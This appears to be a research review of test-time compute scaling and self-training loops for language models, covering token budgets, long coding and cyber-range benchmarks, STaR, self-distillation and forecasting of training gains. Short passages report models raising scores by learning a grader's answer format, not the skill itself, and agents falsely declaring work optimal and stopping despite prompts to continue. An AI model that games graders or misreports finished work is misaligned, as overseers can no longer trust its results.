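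The examples fit better if human time is proportional to tokens raised to a power of 0.7 to 1.0, rather than the reverse. Tokens would then grow as human time raised to a power between 1 and about 1.4. The horizon estimates also suggest this relationship, since 20 times as many tokens increased the horizon only sevenfold. But it remains unconfirmed, because AISI describes the full analysis as forthcoming and McFadyen and colleagues' paper does not contain the exponent.

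Other measurements give conflicting results. *Think Fast* (2026) measured the lengths of problems that models could handle, both in human time and in reasoning tokens, and found that a tenfold increase in human time corresponded to about 15 times as many tokens. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that, on a collection of mathematical programming problems, the tokens most models needed per correct answer grew more slowly than the time taken by the five fastest people. However, that analysis included only problems that a model already solved fairly reliably, and the models were much less reliable on longer problems.

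The difference greatly affects cost forecasts. If tokens grow as human time to the power of 0.7, a 40-hour task would need about 13 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. If human time instead grows as tokens to the power of 0.7, the 40-hour task would need nearly 200 times as many.

### The shape of the curve at large budgets

In its earlier work on security tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. This is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and differences in how many tokens the tasks require are enough to produce it. If the requirements range from 10,000 to 100 million tokens, with equal numbers of tasks in each tenfold band, each tenfold increase in the budget lets the model solve another quarter of the tasks, until none are left. The slope depends on the benchmark's mix of tasks as well as on the model,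 as does coverage over many attempts.

*EdgeBench* (2026) fitted S-curves on a logarithmic axis to agents' progress as they interacted with a task for longer. Unlike a straight line, an S-curve has a ceiling. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. A straight line fitted to results at the available budgets therefore should not be extrapolated far beyond them.

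METR (2026) argues that a score at one fixed level of spending is not a satisfactory measure if returns have not levelled off, and that it can help to report how much further spending adds. If the score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of spending, this would be the number of points gained per doubling of spending. If the score follows a power law, it would be the percentage increase in the score for each 1% increase in spending.

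### Tasks that take people weeks

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR, allows much larger budgets than AISI's. A model must rebuild one of 25 existing programs without access to the source code or the internet. The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the model never sees. Most attempts in the original study had a budget of 1 billion tokens, and the current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt.

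Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests, on a rarely used command. Epoch AI estimates that the job would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks, and even 2 weeks is far more than most coding benchmarks require. Many of those benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, which would have stopped the model long before it finished. One attempt at another large program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

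Soon after the benchmark came out in June 2026, the news site The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 led with 56% and that every model failed the most complex tasks. The original programs' code is public, so the models may have seen it in training. Epoch AI checked for memorised code and found that models succeeded on some programs with no sign of memorisation and failed on others with some sign of it, so memorisation does not seem to explain most of the results.

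MirrorCode shows that a model with a large budget can complete work that would take a person weeks, at least when the goal is exact and a program can check the result. It gives less information about how much the extra tokens helped, because success under one cap is only one point on the curve of performance against budget. A model that finishes a program for $251 gains nothing from another billion tokens on it.

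A more recent AISI test shows how much the gain from a large budget can depend on the model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built without a planned way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours and $168 to reach the goal. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, it succeeded in all 12 attempts. The older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded whenever it completed an attempt, but took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, an even older model, failed every time.

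At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts would have failed under a cap of 50 million tokens, the limit in AISI's earlier set of security challenges. The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. This limits what we can conclude from the test about real companies, but it matters less for comparing models that faced the same network.

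### Why very long attempts stall

A large budget helps only while the model keeps finding useful work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) found that agents on long automated research tasks at first improved faster than independent sampling, then fell behind it as their sessions grew. In one task, agents trying to speed up code for graphics chips repeatedly declared their results optimal and waited, despite prompts to continue. Restarting them did not help, because each agent resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop, and mostly repeated that decision.

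In this case, the software around the model wasted the extra compute. The same model might have progressed further in a fresh conversation that included the best result so far but not the decision to stop. Summaries have a similar weakness, since they can keep a wrong conclusion but omit the details that would have shown it was wrong.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured progress with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The paper proves that independent sampling raises the rating by a constant amount for each doubling of compute. After the software had condensed their history a few times, agents improved no faster than that. On a shape-packing task, the researchers used the point where progress slowed to decide how to divide 100 million tokens. Three sessions scored 264 Elo points higher than one long session and 355 higher than ten short ones. By the usual Elo formula,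 the three sessions would beat the single session about 82% of the time and the ten sessions about 89% of the time. This is only one task, so three sessions may not be best for others, but the result shows that the best division can lie between AISI's two extremes.

The best way to divide a budget also depends on the model. *Infrathon* (2026) gave agents six tasks that required making AI software run faster, and compared one long attempt with two or four shorter ones that used the same total GPU time. GPT-6 Astra did better with the long attempt on all six tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better with shorter attempts on three. Stopping the benchmark's main test early would have made the wrong model look stronger for longer work. Astra led after a quarter of the time, with an average ranking score of 84.0 to Claude's 79.2, but by the halfway point Claude led by 89.6 to 80.0.

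Training may explain some of these differences. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes two kinds of gains. The first comes from compute up to the most a model used on any single task in training, and the second comes from compute beyond that amount. He calls the second kind *compute extrapolation* and argues that it is more recent and that AI companies are still learning to produce it. Tao and colleagues' coding agents fit the first kind, because they stopped improving soon after their runs exceeded the length of their training examples. If Tillman is right, the budget at which a fixed model stops improving depends partly on its training.

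## How does a model improve by training on its own output?

Training can move the point at which extra compute stops helping, and the examples for that training can come from the model itself.

### One round, step by step

Suppose a developer has 1,000 math problems with known final answers. The model writes eight solutions to each, and a program keeps those with the correct final answer, perhaps 2,400 of the 8,000. The developer then *fine-tunes* the model on these solutions, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model will write each token of a kept solution, given the text before it. The updated model then writes eight new solutions to each problem, and the process repeats.

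Most of the kept solutions come from easy problems. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time contributes about seven solutions per round, while one that it solves 1% of the time contributes nothing in 92% of rounds. The training is useful only if it also helps with new problems, so developers measure progress on a separate test.

In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues described an early version of this loop. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and put a few worked examples in the prompt so that it would write out its reasoning. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned on it and repeated the process until performance levelled off. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations, the score rose from about 37% to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

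The basic loop eventually stopped solving new problems, because a problem with no correct attempts adds nothing to the training data. To get around this, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer to each problem it had failed and asked it for reasoning that led to that answer. They then trained the model on that reasoning with the hint removed, as if it had found the reasoning unaided. The filter still checked only the final answer, so with five answer choices, some bad reasoning would have passed because the model guessed correctly.

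Each round of STaR used the latest model to write the data but fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model to avoid overfitting, so only the data carried over between rounds. ReST-EM, which Singh and colleagues described in *Beyond Human Data* (2024), is a later, related method. According to *On-Policy Self-Training*, it also filters solutions against reference answers and needs a new set of problems for every task.

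### Learning from failures, and from a better-informed copy

Filtered fine-tuning discards wrong answers, whereas reinforcement learning can use them. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of answers to one problem, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If two of eight answers are right and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

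*Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reward for the final answer shows whether an attempt succeeded but not where it went wrong. Yet such rewards were enough to make DeepSeek-R1 recheck its work and backtrack. Later studies found similar behaviour in some models before any reinforcement learning, so the training may mostly have made existing behaviour more common.

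In *self-play*, the model takes two roles, one that proposes tasks, sometimes from only a topic, and one that solves them. Absolute Zero and R-Zero are two examples. Some answers can be checked by running code, and for others the system takes a majority vote among the solver's attempts. A vote can reward a mistake that the model makes often, a problem AlphaZero avoided because it could score its games by the rules of chess.

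*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to match the token probabilities of another, the teacher. In *self-distillation*, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its input, such as a worked solution. The student writes an answer without that information. At each token, the teacher's probabilities indicate what the model would probably have written next if it had seen the solution. A 5,000-token answer therefore gives 5,000 training targets, compared with a single reward in reinforcement learning.

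### Where the gain comes from

A round of self-training can help only if the verifier makes the training data better than the model's usual output. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call this improvement the *generation-verification gap*. It equals the average score of the answers the model accepts minus the average score of all its answers. If 20% of a model's answers are right, and 43% of those it accepts are right, the gap is 23 percentage points.

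*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap for methods that select one answer from several, including majority voting. By that definition, the small Llama model in Bay and Yearick's MATH data had a gap of about 18 points.

Song and colleagues give three conditions for a round of self-training to succeed. The answers to a question must vary in quality, the verifier's scores must track that quality, and training must reproduce the filtered answers faithfully. If the new model scores at most ε points below the filtered answers, it improves on the old model by at least the gap between the filtered and original answers, minus ε.

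To measure the gap, they had models write 128 answers to each question and judge every one. The smallest models generally had no positive gap on mathematics, even though they got some answers right. On trivia questions, the 72-billion-weight version of Qwen2 answered 41% correctly, but filtering added less than one percentage point. Checking a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it, so a model that lacks the fact judges its own answer poorly.

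Filtering helps only if the model can carry out the check, even when a task is easy to check in principle. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is far easier than filling one in. On 4-by-4 puzzles, the same 72-billion-weight model solved 9%, and filtering raised this by 17 points, but the smaller models in that family gained essentially nothing.

A score can also rise by more than the gap. After one round, two of the models in Song and colleagues' experiments scored higher than their own filtered answers because they had learned the answer format the grader required, so their mathematics improved by less than their scores did.

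### Sharpening

A model can act as a verifier without writing a judgement, because it assigns a probability to every possible answer. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* uses the term *sharpening* for training that moves probability towards the answers the model rates highly. The simplest rating is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer.

A model may need training to give its own most likely answer because that answer can be hard to find. Suppose the model begins with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. After A, it is equally likely to write any of three answers, so each has a 20% chance overall. After B, it always writes the same answer, which has a 40% chance. If the model picks the most likely word at each step, it starts with A and misses the most likely answer. When answers are thousands of tokens long, finding the most likely one can be computationally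 intractable, although calculating the probability of any given answer is easy.

One form of sharpening squares the probability of each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%. In this example, the B answer goes from 40% to 57%, and a second squaring takes it to 84%. Once an answer has more than half of the probability, picking the most likely word at each step always produces it, so the user no longer needs a search.

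Sharpening helps only if the answers to which the model assigns high probability tend to be right. The researchers tested this by sampling 50 answers to each question and keeping the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often did better than picking the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning on the selected answers also improved performance in the cases they tried. When the model's most probable answer is wrong, sharpening makes the error more frequent, much as taking a majority vote over more samples does.

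If the best-rated answer has probability *p*, finding it once takes 1/*p* draws on average. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any method that only draws and scores answers needs a number of samples that grows with the average of 1/*p* over the questions. Some reinforcement learning methods can do better by deliberately exploring unlikely answers.

### Repeating the round in an idealised model

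The filter formula for resampling gives a simple picture of what repetition could achieve. Each check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *t*/*f*, the share of right answers that the verifier accepts divided by the share of wrong ones. If training reproduces the accepted answers perfectly, the resulting odds become the new model's odds before the next filter, so

odds after *r* rounds = starting odds × (*t*/*f*)^*r*.

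A model that is right 20% of the time has odds of 1 to 4. With a weak verifier for which *t*/*f* = 3, each round triples those odds. They rise to 3 to 4 (43%) after one round, 9 to 4 (69%) after two and 27 to 4 (87%) after three.

The verifier may share the model's mistake. A model that simplifies the square root of *a*² + *b*² to *a* + *b* may, when it checks its own work, accept solutions that use this rule and reject correct ones. If it accepts wrong answers twice as often as right ones, *t*/*f* is ½, and every round makes the model worse. If the model never samples a right answer, the filter has none to keep. The last column of the table combines these cases in an invented benchmark, where *t*/*f* is 3 on 70% of the problems and ½ on 20%, and the model never samples a right answer on the other 10%.

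| Round | *t*/*f* = 3 | *t*/*f* = ½ | No right answer sampled | Whole benchmark |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0% | 18% |
| 1 | 43% | 11% | 0% | 32% |
| 2 | 69% | 6% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 87% | 3% | 0% | 62% |
| 5 | 98% | under 1% | 0% | 69% |

The benchmark score rises every round towards 70%, the share of problems on which the model can produce a right answer and the verifier favours right answers. Meanwhile, the model's accuracy falls steadily on a fifth of the problems.

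Even the first column relies on strong assumptions, including that the verifier stays equally good as the answers change. When Song and colleagues kept the verifier fixed and used stronger models to write the answers, the gap shrank because the remaining mistakes were harder to detect. In practice, *t*/*f* would probably fall over the rounds unless the verifier also improved.

Another assumption is that the verifier's errors are independent from one round to the next. Suppose instead that it always accepts a particular third of the wrong answers and always rejects the others. The first round still raises accuracy from 20% to 43%. But the verifier accepts every wrong answer that remains, so the second round removes none of them and accuracy stays at 43%.

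The formula also assumes perfect learning, including on problems outside the training set. This matters most when the checks are exact, because if *f* is zero, the formula gives 100% after one round on every problem the model ever solves. STaR checked its training answers against an answer key and still needed many rounds, since fitting the kept solutions is easier than solving new problems.

Under the formula's idealised assumptions, a fixed model could reach 87% by returning only answers that pass three independent checks with *t*/*f* = 3. Three rounds of training build the effect of those checks into the weights, so the model then needs only one answer per question and no checks. Training can outperform a fixed model that uses the same checks only if it does something the formula leaves out, such as teaching the model a skill on one problem that lets it solve another.

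### Meta's recursive distillation

A September 2026 study by Yin and colleagues at Meta is one of the clearest recent tests of a recursive loop. They trained models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which can either write long reasoning before answering (*thinking mode*) or go more or less straight to a solution (*non-thinking mode*). Both the student and the teacher used non-thinking mode.

The training set had 14,717 mathematics problems with verified solutions, and each round used 16 of them. The student received only the problem and wrote one response. The teacher had the same weights, but its input also included up to the first 512 tokens of the verified solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The teacher calculated next-token probabilities at each point in the student's response, and training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The updated weights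 served as both student and teacher in the next round.

In the full version, the model also rewrote each response to make it shorter, without seeing the solution. The training data included the rewrites that were shorter than the original, had the correct answer and passed several checks on form. In the 8-billion-weight run, about 72% of the rewrites qualified.

Earlier work on self-distillation froze the teacher at its original weights to keep training stable. Yin and colleagues found a drawback when they gave the teacher and student a fixed set of wrong responses. The original teacher, despite having the solution, gave an average probability of about 90% to ending the response there. At points where a correction did begin, it gave only 33% to the word that started it, such as "Wait". A frozen teacher therefore keeps training the student to stop, even after the student has started learning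 to check its work. With a teacher that was updated each round, the probability of stopping fell to 41% by step 200, and the probability of the correcting word rose to 77%.

Updating the teacher instead of freezing it, with all other conditions identical, raised the 8-billion-weight model's score from 41.04% to 65.97% and the 4-billion-weight model's from 27.29% to 61.88%. The paper's headline advantage of nearly 36 points combines three changes, because the earlier method used for comparison froze the teacher, put the solution in a different part of the prompt and did not train on rewrites. The exact update schedule mattered less, as copying the student into the teacher every ten steps instead of every step still gave 63.47%. Each schedule had only one training run, so small differences between them mean little.

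These scores are averages over 12 attempts at each of 120 competition problems. The next table adds the same models' scores in thinking mode without this training, which is the most important comparison for judging the gain.

| Model | Untrained, non-thinking | Best after recursive training | Untrained, thinking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.2% | 26.9% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.6% | 61.9% | 60.0% |
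| Qwen3-8B | 19.5% | 66.0% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.4% | 66.4% | not reported |

At 4 and 8 billion weights, nearly all of the improvement consists of non-thinking mode catching up to what thinking mode could already do. Consistent with this, the 8-billion-weight model's average response grew from about 3,900 tokens to 17,600, close to the 18,100 it used in thinking mode before self-training. The smallest model never caught up with its own thinking mode, and its score collapsed late in the run.

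The remaining 3.9-point advantage at 8 billion parameters may be partly real, but it comes from choosing the best-looking settings and stopping points. The researchers tried seven weightings for the rewriting part of the training, and the 8-billion-parameter model's scores ranged from 63.4% to 66.0%. With the 4-billion-parameter model, five of the six weightings they tried gave lower scores than the untrained model's thinking mode. They evaluated the checkpoints on the same 120 problems used for the reported scores, which also favours lucky results.

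Length alone doesn't explain the change, because a model trained with the earlier frozen-teacher method stayed at 31% when forced to write 16,000 tokens. The training taught non-thinking mode to use long responses well. But Alibaba had already trained these models to reason at length in thinking mode, so the loop probably made that existing skill available in non-thinking mode.

The 14-billion-weight run fits this explanation. Its score rose from 21.4% to 42.6% by step 20 and 66.4% by step 30, and was 65.2% at step 50. By step 30 the model had trained on at most 480 problems, very few from which to learn so much new mathematics. Without a thinking-mode score for this model, we cannot tell whether the training took it beyond what it could already do.

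The gain in a run on Google's Gemma-4-12B-IT is harder to explain by longer responses. The model's score rose from 56.2% to 63.6%, while its average response stayed at about 8,500 tokens. Again, there is no thinking-mode score for comparison.

GRPO on the same problems raised the 8-billion-weight model's score only from 19.5% to 20.3%, a much smaller gain than self-distillation produced. But the run lasted just 200 steps, so it shows little about what long reinforcement learning runs can do.

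### Training without outside problems or answers

Meta's loop got correct information from verified solutions. *On-Policy Self-Training*, an October 2026 paper from Google and Ulm University, removes that source. It gives the model only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra", and the model writes a question, a worked solution and an answer for each. The teacher then receives these generated solutions as its extra information.

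Two filters replace the human checks. The model must reach the same answer when it solves the question again without seeing the solution, and when it solves a paraphrase of the question. The system then discards questions that the student answers the same way on every attempt, because the teacher would add little. Teacher and student then work as in Meta's study, except that the teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. After training, the researchers test this averaged teacher rather than the student.

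Training raised Gemma 4 E2B's MMLU score without thinking from 37.5% to 47.7%. Before this training, the model already scored 69.9% with thinking, so this gain is also well within its existing ability. The researchers trained and tested models in thinking mode too, which is a fairer test of new ability. In that mode, E2B's MMLU score rose only to 71.1%, but its GSM8K score rose from 72.7% to 80.9%. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 58.4% to 63.0%, and the larger E4B model's average rose from 71.3% to 76.0%.

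Those averages are modest, but they are better evidence of improvement than Meta's larger gains, because the starting point was the stronger mode. Across three runs of the smaller model, the average had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. These results still do not show that the models learned new facts, and according to the paper, the method can only amplify existing knowledge.

The generated solutions contributed much of the gain. When the teacher received no extra information, the model scored 40.6% on MMLU without thinking, compared with 47.7% when the teacher received the generated solutions. Giving the teacher a solution to a different question on the same topic did no better. The method was also robust to many wrong answers. With both filters off, replacing 75% of the generated answers with wrong ones lowered the score from 42.7% to 40.8%. With ordinary fine-tuning on the same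 data, the score fell from 38.8% to 33.1%, below that of the untrained model. Fine-tuning trains the model to copy wrong answers, while the teacher only receives them as input and can still favor reasoning it rates as more plausible.

The update schedule that worked best for Meta, in which the teacher copies the student at every step, raised the MMLU score here to only 38.1%, less than a point above the untrained model. The source of the solutions is probably one reason. Verified solutions keep pulling Meta's teacher back towards correct answers, whereas errors in generated solutions can pass from student to teacher and back. Averaging slows the spread of these errors. The two studies also used different models, tasks and training objectives, so this explanation needs a direct test.

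The filters check only whether the model's answers are consistent, so the weakness in the idealised example remains. A model with a strong tendency towards a wrong answer will give it to both the original question and its paraphrase, and the pair will pass. If the model is sometimes unsure of that answer, the question also passes the second filter, and the teacher then steers the student towards the mistake.

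The only remaining use of human-labelled data was to show when to stop training. The MMLU score was highest after seven rounds and slightly lower after twelve, which the researchers could see only because MMLU has an answer key. They leave the problem of deciding when to stop without labels to future work.

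## Do the gains from self-training follow a predictable curve?

A reliable formula would let a developer forecast from the first few rounds when a self-training loop will peak, and decide whether the later rounds are worth the compute. Researchers have related the gains to the number of rounds, training compute and model size.

### An exponential approach to a ceiling

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for progress over time. It starts from the idea behind the generation-verification gap, that a model can improve as long as it judges answers better than it writes them. The paper calls the model the *solver* when it writes a single answer, and the *verifier* when it writes 16 answers, scores them, discards the low-scoring ones and picks one of the rest according to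 how probable it finds them. Training then makes the chosen answers more likely.

Sun and colleagues measure both roles by *uncertainty*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer, averaged over the questions. Lower is better. An answer with a probability of 37% has an uncertainty of 1.0, and one with a probability of 67% has an uncertainty of 0.4. (Real answers contain many tokens and have far smaller probabilities, so their uncertainties are usually much higher.)

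If *U*ₛ is the solver's uncertainty and *U*ᵥ is the verifier's, two equations describe the training:

d*U*ₛ/d*t* = −α × *E*

d*U*ᵥ/d*t* = −β × *E*

Time *t* is measured in epochs, or passes through the training questions. *E* is the force that drives improvement, and α and β set how strongly the solver and the verifier respond to it. Sun and colleagues assume that the solver responds more strongly (α > β) and that the force is a linear function of the gap, *E* = *k* × (*U*ₛ − *U*ᵥ) − *b*.

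Subtracting the second equation from the first shows how the gap changes. If *b* is zero, the gap shrinks at a rate of *k* × (α − β) times its current size, so each epoch removes the same fraction of it. Both uncertainties therefore approach their final values exponentially. (The ceiling on performance appears here as a floor, because lower uncertainty is better.)

For example, let α = 2, β = 1 and *b* = 0, with the solver starting at 1.0 and the verifier at 0.7. The solver improves twice as fast as the verifier, so the gap of 0.3 closes when the solver has improved by 0.6 and the verifier by 0.3, which leaves both at 0.4. With *k* = 0.69, the gap halves every epoch.

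| Epoch | Solver's uncertainty | Verifier's uncertainty | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Limit | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

In general, the solver's final uncertainty is

(α × starting *U*ᵥ − β × starting *U*ₛ + α × *b*/*k*) / (α − β).

When *b* is positive, training stops with a gap of *b*/*k* still open.

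The formula is very sensitive to the ratio of β to α. If β were 1.2 instead of 1 in the example, both uncertainties would end at 0.25. At β = 1.5 the formula gives −0.2, which is impossible because it would need a probability above 100%. The formula also implies that a solver that starts out worse can end up better, which is hard to believe as a general rule about language models. If the solver's uncertainty started at 1.1 with the same verifier, it would end at 0.3, because the wider gap would lower both uncertainties further.

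### How well the exponential fits

Sun and colleagues trained three small models from Microsoft's Phi family and Llama 3.2 3B for ten epochs, mainly on the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH, but also on the logic questions in ProntoQA and the Python tasks in MBPP. Accuracy on the training questions rose considerably, for example from 30% to 45% for Phi-4-mini on MATH and from 63% to 89% for Llama on GSM8K. For Phi-4-mini on both mathematics datasets, exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty, and the researchers report strong fits for the other models too.

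It is easy to fit an exponential closely to a smooth curve, even one that isn't exponential. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/11 would fall towards zero if continued, but an exponential with a floor above 0.1 accounts for 99% of its variation. A good fit over ten epochs therefore can't establish where a self-training curve will level off.

Sun and colleagues also checked the straight-line assumption directly by plotting how fast the gap closed against its size, and the points lay close to a line. The equations imply that progress depends only on the current gap. Knowing the previous gap made no statistically clear difference in 15 of 16 comparisons, but each comparison had so few points that only a large effect would have been visible.

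The curve fits used all ten epochs. Sun and colleagues suggest fitting the first few epochs to decide how long to train, but they do not report how well such a fit predicts the later epochs.

They did test another prediction of the theory with new training runs. The theory predicts that if some of the training answers come from a stronger model, the final result depends on how many there are, not on when the developer adds them. They added answers from DeepSeek-V3 all in the first epoch, evenly throughout training, or all in the eighth epoch. In three of the four comparisons, the final accuracies were within about one percentage point. In the fourth, Llama on MATH, early use gave 53.5% and late use 51.3%. These results roughly support the theory, but they do not test the exponential shape. The prediction is also less surprising because the derivation assumes updates so small that their order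 hardly affects the result.

The larger problem is that a model can become more certain without becoming more accurate. On GSM8K and MATH, accuracy rose closely in step with falling uncertainty in 14 of 16 combinations of model, dataset and scoring method. Both exceptions were Phi-3.5-mini on MATH. After several epochs, its uncertainty and accuracy both fell, perhaps because it was learning from wrong answers that it considered probable.

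The constants also depend on a model's earlier training. Sun and colleagues compared three versions of a billion-parameter model. The fitted α was 146 for one with only basic fine-tuning and 16 for one that had already been through reinforcement learning, so a curve fitted to one of these versions would predict the other poorly.

### Forecasting later rounds

Benchmark scores from longer loops allow a harder test. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six rounds of self-play on open-ended tasks, such as research questions and writing, which have no single correct answer. One copy of the model, the Challenger, writes a task based on a Wikipedia article. Another copy, the Solver, does the task by searching Wikipedia, without being shown the article. A third copy, which stays fixed, writes marking criteria from the article and grades the Solver's work. The Challenger's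 reward is highest when the Solver gets about half marks, which encourages harder tasks as the Solver improves.

The next table shows the average score of Qwen3-8B on eight separate benchmarks. The third gain was 55% as large as the second. The forecasts in the last column assume exponential progress, with every later gain shrinking by the same factor.

| Round | Score | Gain | Forecast from rounds 1–3 |
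|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 37.7 | | |
| 1 | 39.7 | 2.0 | |
| 2 | 41.9 | 2.2 | |
| 3 | 43.1 | 1.2 | |
| 4 | 43.9 | 0.8 | 43.8 |
| 5 | 44.4 | 0.5 | 44.1 |
| 6 | 44.8 | 0.4 | 44.3 |

The forecast for round 4 was almost exact. But the same calculation puts the ceiling at about 44.5, which the model had passed by round 6. The forecast also underestimated the improvement over the last three rounds by almost a third. Calculating from the last two gains instead puts the ceiling at about 46. The first two gains imply no ceiling, because the second was larger than the first.

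*Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested five self-training methods for three rounds each on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, using GSM8K and a set of medical exam questions called MedQA. Two were STaR and ReST-EM. A third, IRPO, trains the model to prefer right answers over wrong ones. The other two were versions of the paper's own method, HSIR, which filters out repetitive reasoning and recovers failed attempts that had reached the right answer along the way. All five methods used reference answers and began with 1,000 worked examples from DeepSeek-R1.

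The table adds SCOPE's results for three models and applies the same forecasting rule to all eight loops. The rule predicts that gains will shrink as much from the second to the third as they did from the first to the second. Scores for Zhong and colleagues' loops are averages over both datasets and all three model sizes.

| Loop | First gain | Second gain | Third gain, forecast | Third gain, actual |
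|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SCOPE, Qwen3-8B | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| SCOPE, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| SCOPE, OLMo-3-7B | 5.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| STaR | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| ReST-EM | 4.7 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| IRPO | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| HSIR, fine-tuning | 6.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| HSIR, preference training | 8.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The forecast for ReST-EM was within 0.05 points of the actual result. Across all eight loops, though, the average error was 0.6 points, only slightly better than the 0.8 from predicting no third gain. Predicting that the third gain would be half the second would have lowered the average error to 0.4, but such a rule is easy to find once the results are known.

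The third gain was smaller than the second in every loop, so diminishing returns look dependable, at least this early. The rate of decline is much harder to estimate from two gains. The first gain can also include things a model learns only once. In SCOPE, the first round taught the Solver how to search over several turns, which later rounds could not repeat.

Some scores also fell, which the averages don't show. When Zhong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model with IRPO, its GSM8K score rose from 83.9% to 91.4% in the first round and then stayed near 92%. Its MedQA score rose from 62.5% to 64.3%, then fell to 63.2% and 60.6%. The solver-verifier equations cannot produce this rise and fall, because their solver only improves towards its limit.

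### Loops without a smooth curve

*UCoder* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights for six rounds, using programming problems the models wrote themselves. For each problem, the model also wrote about 100 tests and 128 candidate solutions. The method grouped solutions that passed and failed the same tests, then took the training example from the largest group. This relies on correct programs behaving alike and wrong ones failing in different ways.

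Wu and colleagues published ten benchmark scores per round. The table gives their plain averages for the two larger models.

| Round | 14 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50.9 | 54.4 |
| 1 | 52.5 | 54.9 |
| 2 | 51.6 | 54.2 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 54.4 |
| 4 | 51.6 | 55.9 |
| 5 | 53.8 | 54.9 |
| 6 | 53.4 | 54.9 |

After four rounds, the 14-billion-weight model seemed to have stalled below its first-round score. The fifth round then added 2.2 points, the largest gain of the run. The bigger model ended only half a point above its starting score. (For the 7-billion-weight model, the published scores for rounds 2 and 4 are identical on all ten tests, probably because of a copying error, so its curve is not reliable.)

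Wu and colleagues report that performance peaked at round 6 for the smallest model, round 5 for the middle one and round 4 for the largest. They describe the later changes as mild oscillation. The trend towards earlier peaks in larger models rests on one run per size, and the differences between neighbouring rounds are often as large as the total gain. Picking the best round on the same benchmarks used to report its score also inflates that score.

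Self-training can also fail without any sign in the first rounds. Kwan and colleagues ran SCOPE without the checks that reject vague or irrelevant tasks, and separately without the penalty for long answers. Both versions stayed close to the full system for two rounds, so no curve fitted to those rounds could have distinguished the outcomes that followed. In the third round, the average fell to 37.4 without the checks and 32.8 without the penalty, below the original model's 37.7, while the full system rose to 43.1.

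The effects of smaller design differences also grew over successive rounds. Leaving out any one of SCOPE's four types of training task lowered performance by at least 0.24 points after one round and at least 1.55 after three. A short trial may therefore be a poor way to choose between two training recipes.

Measuring the Solver's progress requires outside benchmarks, because its training scores also depend on how hard the Challenger's tasks are. With Qwen3-8B as the Solver, the average score fell from 0.53 to 0.50 to 0.48 over three rounds even though the model improved throughout, because the Challenger kept making the tasks harder.

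### Compute instead of rounds

A long reinforcement learning run updates the weights many times, so researchers plot the score against compute instead of counting rounds. The S-curve that Khatri and colleagues used to forecast their 100,000-GPU-hour run is

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*).

*R*₀ is the score before training, *C* is the compute used so far, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

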